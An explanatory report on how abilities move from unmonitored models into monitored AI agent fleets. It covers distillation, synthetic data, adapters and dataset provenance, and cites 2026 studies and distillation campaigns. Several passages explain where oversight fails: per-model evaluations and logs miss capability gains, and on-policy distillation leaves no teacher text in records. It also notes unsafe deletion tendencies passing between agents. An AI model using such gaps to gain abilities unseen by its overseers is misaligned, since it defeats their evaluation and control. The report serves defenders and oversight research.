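# How capabilities pass from unmonitored models into monitored agent fleets

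## What does it mean for a capability to move into a monitored fleet?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software, for example by reading files, running commands or sending messages. An agent fleet is a large number of such agents run by one organisation, usually on a few shared models. A careful organisation tests each model before deployment and logs what its agents do. But models get much of their ability from other models. Developers train new models on the answers of existing ones, average the weights of several models, and load add-ons from public repositories. Some of these sources are unmonitored models, meaning the people responsible for the fleet neither log nor evaluate their use. An unmonitored model is not necessarily malicious, and its owner may run it carefully.

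Suppose a company evaluates a coding agent. The agent fixes small bugs reliably but fails nearly every task that needs coordinated changes across several files, and the company approves it based on those results. Months later, an engineer downloads a stronger model, runs it on a private server, collects its solutions to a few thousand programming tasks, and trains the company's agent on them. The agent can now make the multi-file changes. The company still logs everything the agent does, but it has no record of the stronger model, and its evaluation report still lists the agent as failing these tasks.

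The company is invented, but the engineer's method is ordinary. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained a mid-sized coding agent on the recorded work of a stronger model. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues in which a fix counts only if the failing tests now pass and no working test breaks. The agent solved 49.5% of the issues, or 54.2% with a longer context window. Generating the data and training an agent that beat earlier fully open ones cost about $2,000 in total. To check the stronger model's solutions, the researchers had it change some code, describe the change, and then attempt the same change again from the description alone. They compared the two versions line by line instead of running tests. At the scales they tried, stricter checking made almost no difference to the trained agent's performance. Shen and colleagues published their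 model, data and code, but a company that did the same thing privately would have such a record only if it chose to keep one.

### Weights, training and tests

A language model is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the others. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers pre-train the network by exposing it to billions or trillions of examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data, to suit the model to a task or make it more useful in general. Fine-tuning can be much smaller in scale. Pre-training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, whereas the $2,000 version of SERA took the equivalent of 40 days on one chip.

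A model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. After "the capital of France is", for instance, most of the probability falls on "Paris" and a little on words such as "a" or "located". These output probabilities hold more information than the finished text because they also show how likely each alternative was. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can read all of them, but customers of a commercial service often get only the text.

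Developers make an agent by surrounding a model with software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software executes it and returns an observation, and the loop repeats until the task ends. The record of these actions and observations is called a trajectory, and Shen and colleagues used trajectories as training data.

An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a model or system can do, how it behaves, or where it is vulnerable. Organisations usually rely on per-model evaluation, in which they test one version of a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour and approve that version based on the result. Fine-tuning produces a different set of weights, even if the product name stays the same.

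### Capability and trait

A capability is what a model or agent can do at its best, measured by success on tasks. A trait is what it tends to do when several actions are open to it. Most of the research literature calls this a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally makes the same distinction.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) gives a clear example of a trait. An agent has to deal with a suspicious file, which it could delete, archive, or flag for review. Nothing in the task calls for deletion. Any competent agent can delete a file, but the paper measures the agent's deletion propensity, which is the average probability it places on destructive actions across many ambiguous tasks of this kind.

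The two need different mathematics, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, explain. For capability they start from a standard formula in the theory of testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success rises as capability passes difficulty. More capability never lowers the chance of success. As a made-up example, suppose a = 1 and the coding agent's multi-file tasks have difficulty 3. At capability 1, the agent succeeds about 12% of the time. If fine-tuning raises its capability to 4, it succeeds about 73% of the time on the same tasks.

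A trait can be too strong as well as too weak, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use a curve with two sides:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the trait, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the curve so that its peak is 1. One test item offers a choice between a certain $10, a one-in-two chance of $30, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of $500. The $30 gamble is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 for the certain option and $5 for the $500 gamble). A reckless system takes the $500 gamble and an over-cautious one takes the $10, so both win less on average than they could. As u goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the one for capability.

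For someone in charge of a fleet, this means that a capability score is a poor guide to propensity, and vice versa. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted task success better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models would use dangerous tools if they had them, found general capability largely unrelated to safety propensity. So if the company in the example retested its agent and found it much better at multi-file changes, the company still wouldn't know whether the agent had become more inclined to delete things along the way.

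### Where an agent keeps what it has gained

So far the gain has sat in the weights, but it can sit elsewhere. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, describe an agent as

A = (M, R, H)

where M is the model (or models), R the reusable artifacts outside it, such as memories, instructions and programs, and H the harness, the software that supplies context, runs tools and controls the workflow.

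The running example involves a teacher agent, whose work is the source, and a student agent, which gains from it. The teacher has to adapt some code to a new release of a library. It first replaces an outdated function everywhere, but the full test suite shows that this broke something. It then undoes the change, makes a small local fix, and runs all the tests again. The general lesson is to reproduce the failure first, keep edits local, test narrowly and then widely, and roll back if anything breaks. A student agent could hold this lesson in any of its parts.

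| Part of the student | Form the lesson takes |
|---|---|
| Model (M) | Fine-tuning changes the weights, so that the model itself tends to choose these steps |
| Artifacts (R) | A skill file or script sets out the steps, and the agent loads it for repair work |
| Harness (H) | A controller runs the tests after each edit and forces a rollback when one fails |

You could not tell from a finished repair which of these had happened. An item's category depends on what it does when the agent runs, regardless of its file format. An adapter, a small set of extra weights, counts as part of the model even when it comes as a separate file, because it changes the model's computation. A script the agent can call is an artifact, and the rule for when to call it is part of the harness.

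Luo and colleagues therefore define competence for the whole agent, as its average score over a stated range of tasks, in a stated environment and within a stated budget of resources. By this definition, a company can verify that its weights file has not changed and still have a more capable agent than the one it tested. To find out which part is responsible, they propose restoring the changed parts to their old state one at a time, under the same budget, and seeing when the new behaviour disappears. Tracing the gain back to its source is harder, because a good answer from a teacher may depend on its model, a document it looked up, and a checking step that forced a revision, and no one can tell from the answer alone how much each contributed.

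### How a source comes to be unmonitored

The simplest case, as in the example, is an open-weight model. Anyone can download its weights and run it on their own hardware, where its developer has no logs. Safety filters that come with the weights work only while the user leaves them on.

A developer's internal research model can also be a source. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) counts generating training data among the privileged tasks that shape a developer's own research and infrastructure. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as upstream of external deployment and points out that regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist or what they can do. Developers can still monitor their internal models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out measures for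 each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and further protections for external deployment. For this report, that monitoring counts only if someone responsible for the fleet can see the results, so a model that its developer monitors closely may be unmonitored from a customer's point of view.

A buyer usually knows only the product that a vendor delivers, which may be a finished agent, a fine-tuned model or a batch of training examples. The vendor may have used any number of other models to make it, and may have tested them all, but the buyer won't see the results unless the contract requires the vendor to share them.

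Another source is public datasets of unknown origin. A collection of solved programming problems may be the work of people, of one model or of several, and the person who uploaded it may not know which. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers' openness about training data is limited and inconsistent. Datasets of unknown origin are probably the most difficult source for a defender, because if nobody knows which model produced the data, the defender cannot ask for that model's evaluation.

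Transfer from any of these sources can be deliberate or accidental. The engineer in the example deliberately picked a stronger model. The transfer would be accidental if a team downloaded a dataset to improve its agent's writing style and the agent also got better at debugging because a capable model wrote the examples.

Deliberate transfer is often legitimate. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls distillation authorised when it happens within a company or under a permissive licence. Adversarial distillation relies on covert or indirect access, often in breach of the developer's terms. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) defines it as systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another. Developers worry that it copies capabilities without the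 safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new defences have cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%.

These accounts come from the teacher's owners, who lose sight of the student. A fleet operator can watch the student but cannot see the teacher. If someone releases a copied model, it could also become the unmonitored teacher of a fleet whose operator has never heard of the original campaign.

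### The four routes, and when a transfer matters

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs or output probabilities. Synthetic data is training data that a model has written, rewritten or graded, and it can change hands many times before anyone trains on it. Merging combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically, without training. An adapter, most often a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is a small set of weights that changes a model when loaded with it. The boundary between distillation and synthetic data is loose. For example, Shen and colleagues released 200,000 trajectories that they had used for distillation, and anyone who downloads those files can use them as synthetic data.

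A transfer matters to the people responsible for a fleet when the student gains something new, the gain persists, and no later check measures it.

It is hard to establish that a capability is new to the student. A fair test compares the student's performance before and after training, using the same tasks, artifacts, harness and budget. Even then, poor prompts in the first evaluation may have missed an ability the student already had, which a little training then brought out. Either way, the agent is more capable than the operator's records show, but only a new capability can be traced to the teacher. The teacher's own performance gives some idea of how large the gain could be. Shen and colleagues describe a student's performance as largely bounded by its teacher's, but their own student matched or exceeded its teacher on one codebase after training on about 8,000 trajectories from it, at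 a cost of $1,300.

Transfer differs from assistance in that the knowledge persists. Luo and colleagues count a case as agent distillation only if the knowledge stays available to the student after its access to the teacher ends. An agent that asks a stronger model for advice during a task qualifies only if it keeps the advice, for example by saving it to a memory that it will consult next week. This matters to a defender because shutting down the private server would stop the advice but would not remove what an agent had already learned by training on the server's solutions.

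The company could detect the transfer afterwards by running its old evaluation again on the fine-tuned agent. The agent would now succeed at the multi-file tasks, and the company could reconsider what the agent is allowed to do. Logs are a weaker safeguard. They would contain the new multi-file changes from the first day, but a successful change looks much like any other entry, so someone would have to compare it with the old evaluation report to notice anything odd.

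## How much capability does a student gain from a stronger model's outputs?

The engineer in the running example trained the company's agent on a few thousand solutions from a stronger model. In published experiments like this, the gain ranges from about ten percentage points for a student that could already do much of the work to more than forty for one that could do hardly any of it. The gain also depends on the form of the data, and a stronger teacher does not always produce a better student.

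### Probabilities, text and the student's own attempts

In its original technical sense, distillation means matching the teacher's output probabilities. The training software shows both models the same text. At each position, it reads off the probability that each model gives to every possible next token. It then measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

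D_KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_v q(v) · ln( q(v) / p(v) )

Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when both models give every token the same probability and positive otherwise.

In a made-up example, a coding agent has a vocabulary of three tokens, "read", "test" and "edit". It has just received a bug report, and its next command can begin with any of them.

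| Next token | Teacher | Student before training | Student after some training |
|---|---|---|---|
| read | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| test | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| edit | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| KL divergence from the teacher | | 0.70 | 0.04 |

Before training, the student assigns too high a probability to editing. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.6), which is about 0.88 + 0 − 0.18 = 0.70. This number is the loss, which training is meant to reduce. The software calculates how a small change in each of the student's weights would affect the loss, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it.

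Customers of a commercial model can rarely do this, because they usually receive only the text. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most people now use "distillation" to mean fine-tuning on the teacher's text. The software treats each token the teacher wrote as the right answer, and the loss at that position is −ln p(token), where p(token) is the probability the student gives that token. If the teacher wrote "read" and the student gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The loss falls to 0.51 once the student gives "read" a probability of 0.6.

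The text alone does not show that the teacher also gave "test" a probability of about 20%. If the teacher answered the same bug report a thousand times, "test" would appear in about 200 of the answers, and a student trained on all of them would come close to matching the teacher's full set of probabilities. But real datasets rarely contain more than a few answers to the same prompt, so each token of text teaches the student less than a full set of probabilities would.

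Whichever of these signals it uses, a student that trains only on the teacher's outputs never trains on the situations that its own mistakes create. On-policy distillation addresses this by using the student's own attempts at a task. The teacher computes next-token probabilities at every position in an attempt, and training reduces the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. Suppose the student begins with "edit", a token to which the teacher gives a low probability. Training makes the student less likely to begin that way, but the attempt continues from there, so the student also learns what the teacher would do after a premature edit.

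*Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with using this method on agents. By the time the teacher comments on a bad tool call, the software has already run it, and the result affects everything the student does next. In the paper's version, the teacher checks each complete turn and corrects it if necessary before any tool runs.

On-policy distillation requires access to the teacher's probabilities, so it suits open-weight models and a developer's own models best. The engineer's private server would provide that access. In the ordinary version, the teacher contributes only probabilities, so anyone who later inspected the saved training text would find only text written by the company's own agent.

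### Training on whole trajectories

For agents, the training text is usually a trajectory. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, write one as

τ = (s, u, (a₀, o₀), (a₁, o₁), …, (a_T, o_T))

where s is the system message with the agent's standing instructions, u is the description of the task, and each action a comes with the observation o that the environment returned. The loss adds up −ln p over every token of every action, given everything that came before it:

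L = − Σ_τ Σ_t Σ_j ln p(a_t,j | s, u, all earlier steps, and the earlier tokens of a_t)

Training keeps the observations in the student's context but computes no loss on them. Otherwise, as Park and colleagues note, the student would learn to reproduce the environment's output. In the library repair from the previous section, the student would have the failing test report in its context and learn to write the rollback that followed, but not the report itself.

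Developers commonly keep only the trajectories that solved their task, but Slinko and colleagues found that training on failed ones helped nearly as much. They took 5,000 solved and 5,000 failed trajectories from a public collection and used them to train Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model that initially scored 7.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Training on only the solved trajectories raised its score to 30.9%, and training on only the failed ones raised it to 28.5%, a gain about nine-tenths as large. Training on all 10,000 also brought it to 28.5%.

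The likely reason is that most steps in a failed attempt are sound. The researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet label the steps, and it judged only about 7% of those in failed attempts to be harmful. When they kept all the trajectories but removed the loss on those harmful steps, the student reached 32.2%. The labels were rough, matching human labels on 59% of a sample of 444 steps. Discarding failed attempts would therefore lose some training value, and a company that assumed they were harmless would badly underestimate what a student can learn from them. Claude 4 Sonnet's labels also influenced the student, even though it wrote none of the training text.

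### What the experiments measured

*Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) is among the largest public collections of such data, with 207,489 trajectories in nine programming languages. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote the half with explicit reasoning, and Qwen3.5-122B wrote the rest. The paper's best student model solves 61.7% of SWE-bench Verified.

The student, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, already performed well before training. Its published starting score is 51.6%, and it scored 50.0% when the researchers ran it themselves. The trained student's 61.7% comes from a different harness. In the harness that produced the 50.0%, the trained student scores 60.2%, so the fairest estimate of the gain is about ten points.

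Two sibling models without the coding specialisation started much lower, at 22.0%. After training on the parts of the collection that suited them, they reached 56.0% and 55.3% at best. Their gains were more than three times as large as the coding model's, but all three students finished within about six points of one another. A large gain may therefore be due more to the student's weak start than to unusually powerful data.

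The specialised student had more room to improve outside Python. On a multilingual version of the benchmark, its score rose from 33.5% to 57.1%. In the other harness it scored only 48.4%, partly because it got stuck in loops on 5 to 10% of tasks.

A student can improve at a task that its training data doesn't contain. In *HYBRID-GYM*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 4,470 trajectories from simple exercises, such as finding a function from its description or locating the code behind a bug report. None of the exercises asked for a bug fix, but the student's score on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 32.4%. It also improved at writing tests (9.0% to 16.9%) and building libraries (8.3% to 13.5%).

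In part, the student learned basic discipline. Before training, it repeated the same action three times in a row in 29% of its attempts, and afterwards in 2%. Drawing the exercises from the same code repositories as the benchmark brought no extra improvement, which suggests that the student was picking up general habits rather than memorising particular codebases. This is a problem for defenders, because someone who read the exercises might reasonably conclude that the agent had practised searching code and see no obvious reason to retest its bug fixing.

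Hiding a model's reasoning does not prevent the transfer either. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they act, and several providers hide it, partly to make distillation harder. In *COT-PROXY*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained students on the visible actions of a closed model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with and without the short reasoning summaries its service returns. They also used a KL loss, measured on unrelated prompts, to keep each student close to its original behaviour.

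One test was AppWorld, in which an agent operates everyday applications on a user's behalf. Training on actions alone raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, from 7.3% to 35.1%. Adding the summaries raised it to 48.2%. The training set held just 270 trajectories, from three attempts at each of 90 tasks.

The table compares these results. "Before" and "after" are the percentages of tasks solved, and the rows for GPT-5.6 Luna include the reasoning summaries.

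| Study | Teacher | Student | Trajectories | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues | MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 207,489 | SWE-bench Verified | 50.0 | 60.2 |
| Xie and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, Qwen3-235B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4,470 | SWE-bench Verified | 7.0 | 32.4 |
| Kopiczko and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-4B | 2,970 | SWE-bench Verified | 2.7 | 27.8 |
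| Kopiczko and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-32B | 2,970 | SWE-bench Verified | 5.8 | 35.2 |
| Kopiczko and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-4B | 270 | AppWorld | 7.3 | 48.2 |
| Kopiczko and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-32B | 270 | AppWorld | 11.5 | 59.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna solves 89.3% of the AppWorld tasks and 88.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Its students therefore closed between half and three-fifths of the gap to their teacher on AppWorld, and about a third of it on SWE-bench Verified. The trained students' SWE-bench figures come from single training runs, so another run could easily differ by a few points.

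The same researchers also tested the other abilities of a version of Qwen3-4B that had learned AppWorld from an open model, Qwen3.6-27B. Its AppWorld score had risen from 7.3% to 34.5%. Its scores on standard tests of mathematics, instruction following and general knowledge moved by less than two points, so an organisation that reran only those tests would have seen almost no change.

### Why the strongest teacher is not always the best

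Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared four teachers in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* to test whether the strongest model makes the best teacher. They turned questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into tasks for an agent working in a command-line terminal, and kept tasks that all four teachers had solved. They then trained the same students on 8,100 successful trajectories from each teacher and tested them on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0.

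| Teacher | Teacher's own score | 8B student | 32B student | Actions that follow a relevant check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 5.6% | 15.5% | 2.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 8.6% | 19.5% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 10.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |

The weakest solver produced the best students at both sizes, and the strongest solver produced the worst. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how the solvers work. DeepSeek-V3.2 tends to look at a file before changing it and to check the result afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 often goes almost directly to the solution, taking 3.8 turns on average against DeepSeek's 7.3. This works for a strong model because it guesses the file's contents correctly. A student that copies the short sequence of commands without the knowledge behind it will guess wrong. The last column of the table gives the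 share of actions that an agent takes after inspecting the relevant file or directory.

The researchers tried to rule out simpler explanations for DeepSeek's advantage as a teacher. Length alone did not help, since DeepSeek's longest successful trajectories trained slightly worse students than its shortest ones for the same tasks. DeepSeek also remained the best teacher when they removed every trajectory that contained an error message, so the advantage did not come from watching a teacher recover from errors. Removing the loss on some of the relevant checks lowered the 32B student's score from 20.6% to 17.2%, whereas removing the same amount of training signal at random lowered it by only 1.5 points. A 32B student trained on 2,500 *failed* DeepSeek trajectories scored 16.1%, slightly above the student trained on 8,100 of Claude's successes. The 8B student, however, scored only 3.5% when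 trained on those failures.

This is good evidence that visible checking helps, but the experiment's design also removes a strong teacher's main advantage. The researchers kept only tasks that every teacher could solve, which excluded the hard ones for which a weak teacher has no successful trajectory to offer. When Kopiczko and colleagues compared two teachers on the same AppWorld training tasks, the stronger teacher produced the better student. Qwen3-4B reached 48.2% with GPT-5.6 Luna as its teacher and 34.5% with Qwen3.6-27B, which solves 60.7% of the tasks itself.

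Sometimes only the format of a stronger model's outputs keeps a student from learning from them. Xie and colleagues had several models solve the same exercises in locating the code behind a bug report. Training on trajectories from Claude and Qwen3-235B improved the student, but training on successful trajectories from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, left it worse than it had been without any training. They found that o3-mini often put its reasoning in one turn and its tool call in the next. The student had learned to write turns of pure reasoning, and it stopped calling tools altogether. When the researchers joined each piece of reasoning to the action that followed it and trained again on the otherwise unchanged trajectories, the student improved.

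The data therefore already contained the knowledge. If a company trains a student on a dataset and finds no improvement, that result applies only to that dataset, format and student. Another team could reformat the same files and train a more capable agent on them.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

These experiments involved between a few hundred and about 200,000 trajectories. The campaigns that American AI companies reported during 2026 were far larger. In February, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese developers had exchanged over 16 million messages with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. All three mainly targeted Claude's agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's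 campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic had accused seven China-based labs, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. At the end of that month, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI had made a similar accusation against Moonshot.

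In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), went further than the companies had. Their joint advisory on the campaigns names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy, not merely a supplement. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones.

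### How much do the campaigns contribute?

Knowing that someone sent millions of requests to Claude is not enough to establish how much their models improved. The Frontier Model Forum considers agentic coding a particularly valuable target because copying it can transfer the ability to carry out whole tasks. It says the gain depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power the copier has for training, but it does not quantify the gain.

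The most developed case for a large effect is *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its argument rests heavily on scale. Lambert had estimated in Interconnects that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By another estimate, DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on just 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that even a third of the extracted total would exceed R1's fine-tuning set by orders of magnitude.

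A third of the total is only 50 to 133 billion tokens, or roughly 8 to 21 times R1's set. The companies took unequal shares. On Lambert's assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges amount to fewer than 4 billion tokens, and he expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model. MiniMax's share would be at least 130 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model from Lambert's own institute. Lambert accepted that MiniMax's share could meaningfully improve a model.

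CNAS also points to the companies' behaviour. In a fiercely competitive market, they spent money and effort on these campaigns and adapted quickly when new models appeared. The think tank argues that this would have been a remarkable mistake if the data were not helping them. This is a sensible reason to infer that the data had some value, but it doesn't show whether the saving was modest or decisive. CNAS acknowledges that nobody has measured the gain directly. That would require training the same large model with and without the extracted data, and outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars that the runs would cost.

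Sceptics base their case on where in training a model gets its ability. After fine-tuning on examples, leading developers train their models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker such as a test suite scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The attempts have to be the model's own, so another model's answers cannot replace them.

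In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that distillation therefore mainly seeds useful behaviour early on, and that much work remains afterwards. He expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows. He thinks it helps most when a model moves into a new field where its developer has few examples of its own. He observes that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model, which fits what Yang and colleagues found.

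Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, takes a similar view. He says distilled data is an efficient way to get a model started, but the major advances come from reinforcement learning. His best evidence is DeepSeek's R1 paper, in which the company trained one reasoning model from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, without reasoning examples. This worked, though less efficiently. He argues that a developer that lost access to American models could do the same or have people write the first examples.

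The R1 precedent shows that a developer can do without a teacher, but not how much the developers that used one gained from it. It is also hard to divide the credit between distillation and reinforcement learning, because the two stages depend on each other. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, about 98% of the problems will produce no success for reinforcement learning to build on. If some distilled examples first raise its success rate to one in ten, about 81% of the problems will produce at least one success. Reinforcement learning might then supply most of the measured improvement, but with only 16 attempts per problem, most of that improvement would not have happened without the examples. CNAS similarly argues that a model that starts out better can solve more of the problems it meets later and learns more from them.

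Park and colleagues offer a small piece of direct evidence that differences from distillation can persist through later training. They trained students with two versions of on-policy distillation, then gave both the same amount of reinforcement learning. Students from the better version still scored 2.5 points higher on search tasks and 2.8 points higher on visual ones, counting the best of four attempts. However, the experiment has no group that skipped distillation, and it is tiny compared with the training of a commercial model.

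The two sides contradict each other on at least one factual point. Lambert judged from the release dates that Claude Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI state that Moonshot extracted significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train that model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the agencies some support, since it mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model. But the agencies' advisory does not measure what Kimi K3 gained, and its dates may be unreliable. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

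Both camps have a stake in the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the teacher models, and Millidge says that Zyphra distils from other models too. But they disagree less than the rhetoric suggests. The sceptics accept that distillation saves time and money, which is also much of what the agencies allege. It is still unclear how much it saves a developer that can run reinforcement learning at great scale.

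Most fleet operators are not in that position. A company that fine-tunes a mid-sized agent on a stronger model's trajectories, and stops there, is doing almost exactly what the experiments did, so the gains measured in them are a better guide to what it can expect than the argument about Chinese laboratories.

The campaigns can still reach such a company indirectly. CNAS notes that once one developer has absorbed a model's abilities, others can distil from that developer. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude and Gemini models to improve its M2 model. A later model in the same series, MiniMax-M2.5, wrote 51.7% of the trajectories in *Open-SWE-Traces*. Nobody has shown that any particular skill passed from Claude through MiniMax's models to the students trained on that collection. But a company that downloads the collection will see MiniMax-M2.5 named as a teacher and cannot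 tell from that name which models taught MiniMax-M2.5.

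## What happens when generated data loses the name of the model that made it?

The engineer in the running example chose a teacher, but teams often train on a dataset without choosing one. They download it because it is popular or covers the right subject, and whichever models helped to make it become the student's teachers. A company that downloads *Open-SWE-Traces* can see that MiniMax-M2.5 wrote about half of it. Other datasets have been filtered, mixed and rewritten several times, and at some point people stopped recording which models were involved.

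### What each model contributes

*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) documents unusually clearly which models did what in creating exercises for agents that operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 set up 200 programs with realistic data and wrote about five tasks for each. Gemini 3 Pro used these as examples and wrote about 75 more per program. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, attempted the tasks, and a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, graded the attempts. The student, a Qwen model with two billion parameters, trained on roughly 2,000 of Kimi's successful trajectories. Its pass rate on new tasks rose from 1.6% to 4.4%, and its average score, which includes partial credit, rose from 12.7 to 22.5 out of 100.

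Kimi K2.5 wrote all the answers, and the model that writes the answers passes on the most capability. A trajectory can contain hundreds of actions, each paired with the screen that prompted it, so the student model sees how to do the task from start to finish.

A model that invents tasks passes on its judgment of what is worth practising, but not how to do it. For example, the student never saw how Claude configured a hospital records system. Some of Claude's skill still carried over into the other models' work. Gemini 3 Pro's tasks started up correctly 88.9% of the time when it had Claude's examples to follow, compared with 55.2% without them. A model can also set tasks that it cannot complete. Aggarwal and colleagues had an agent write one especially hard task per program, and GPT-5.4, the best model they tested on these, passed only 27.5%. A student that practises such tasks by reinforcement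 learning could therefore become better at them than the model that wrote them.

Grading passes on much less, because a pass or fail verdict gives at most one bit of information about an attempt that may run to thousands of words. The grader may not need to be good at the task either, because in this project it had an answer key taken from the setup scripts. With the key and a checklist, it agreed with human graders on 93.3% of a sample of 60 attempts. A model that gave a single verdict without them agreed on 81.7%. But the grader decides which attempts the student sees, and where no answer key exists it relies on its own judgement, as with Claude 4 Sonnet's step labels in the previous section.

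Text rewritten by a model is harder to classify. Suppose a programmer posts only "pin it to version 2.3" on a forum, and a model expands this into a clear explanation of why later versions fail. A student model that learns from the explanation to diagnose similar failures has learned partly from the first model, though the dataset's description may mention only the forum.

If someone kept a record of only the model that wrote the answers, the *Gym-Anything* data would carry Kimi K2.5's name and no other.

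### How datasets absorb one another

In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to read the documentation of 83 influential fine-tuning datasets and trace their sources. They found 430 datasets with 971 links between them. The chains of sources had an average depth of 2.9 steps in mathematics and 2.1 in code. They describe data made entirely from scratch as rare.

In one of their cases, problems from Omni-Math, a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics, entered a training dataset without the benchmark's name. Two other training datasets, DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset and Big-Math-RL-Verified, took problems directly from Omni-Math, and the makers of Caco-1.3M then built on those two. They never added Omni-Math themselves, but 37.95% of the benchmark's problems ended up in their data. A model trained on Caco-1.3M might do well on Omni-Math because it had already seen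 the problems, and someone who checked only the list of datasets that went into Caco-1.3M would not find the benchmark there. A teacher model's answers can also pass from one dataset to the next without the model's name.

Mixing datasets can also give one source more weight than anyone intended. Fast-Math-R1-SFT includes both OpenR1-Math-220k and Light-R1-SFTData, which already contains OpenR1-Math-220k. Li and colleagues found that 5.3% of Fast-Math-R1-SFT was redundant, counting only exact copies. The figure for another dataset, open-instruct-v1, was 46.5%.

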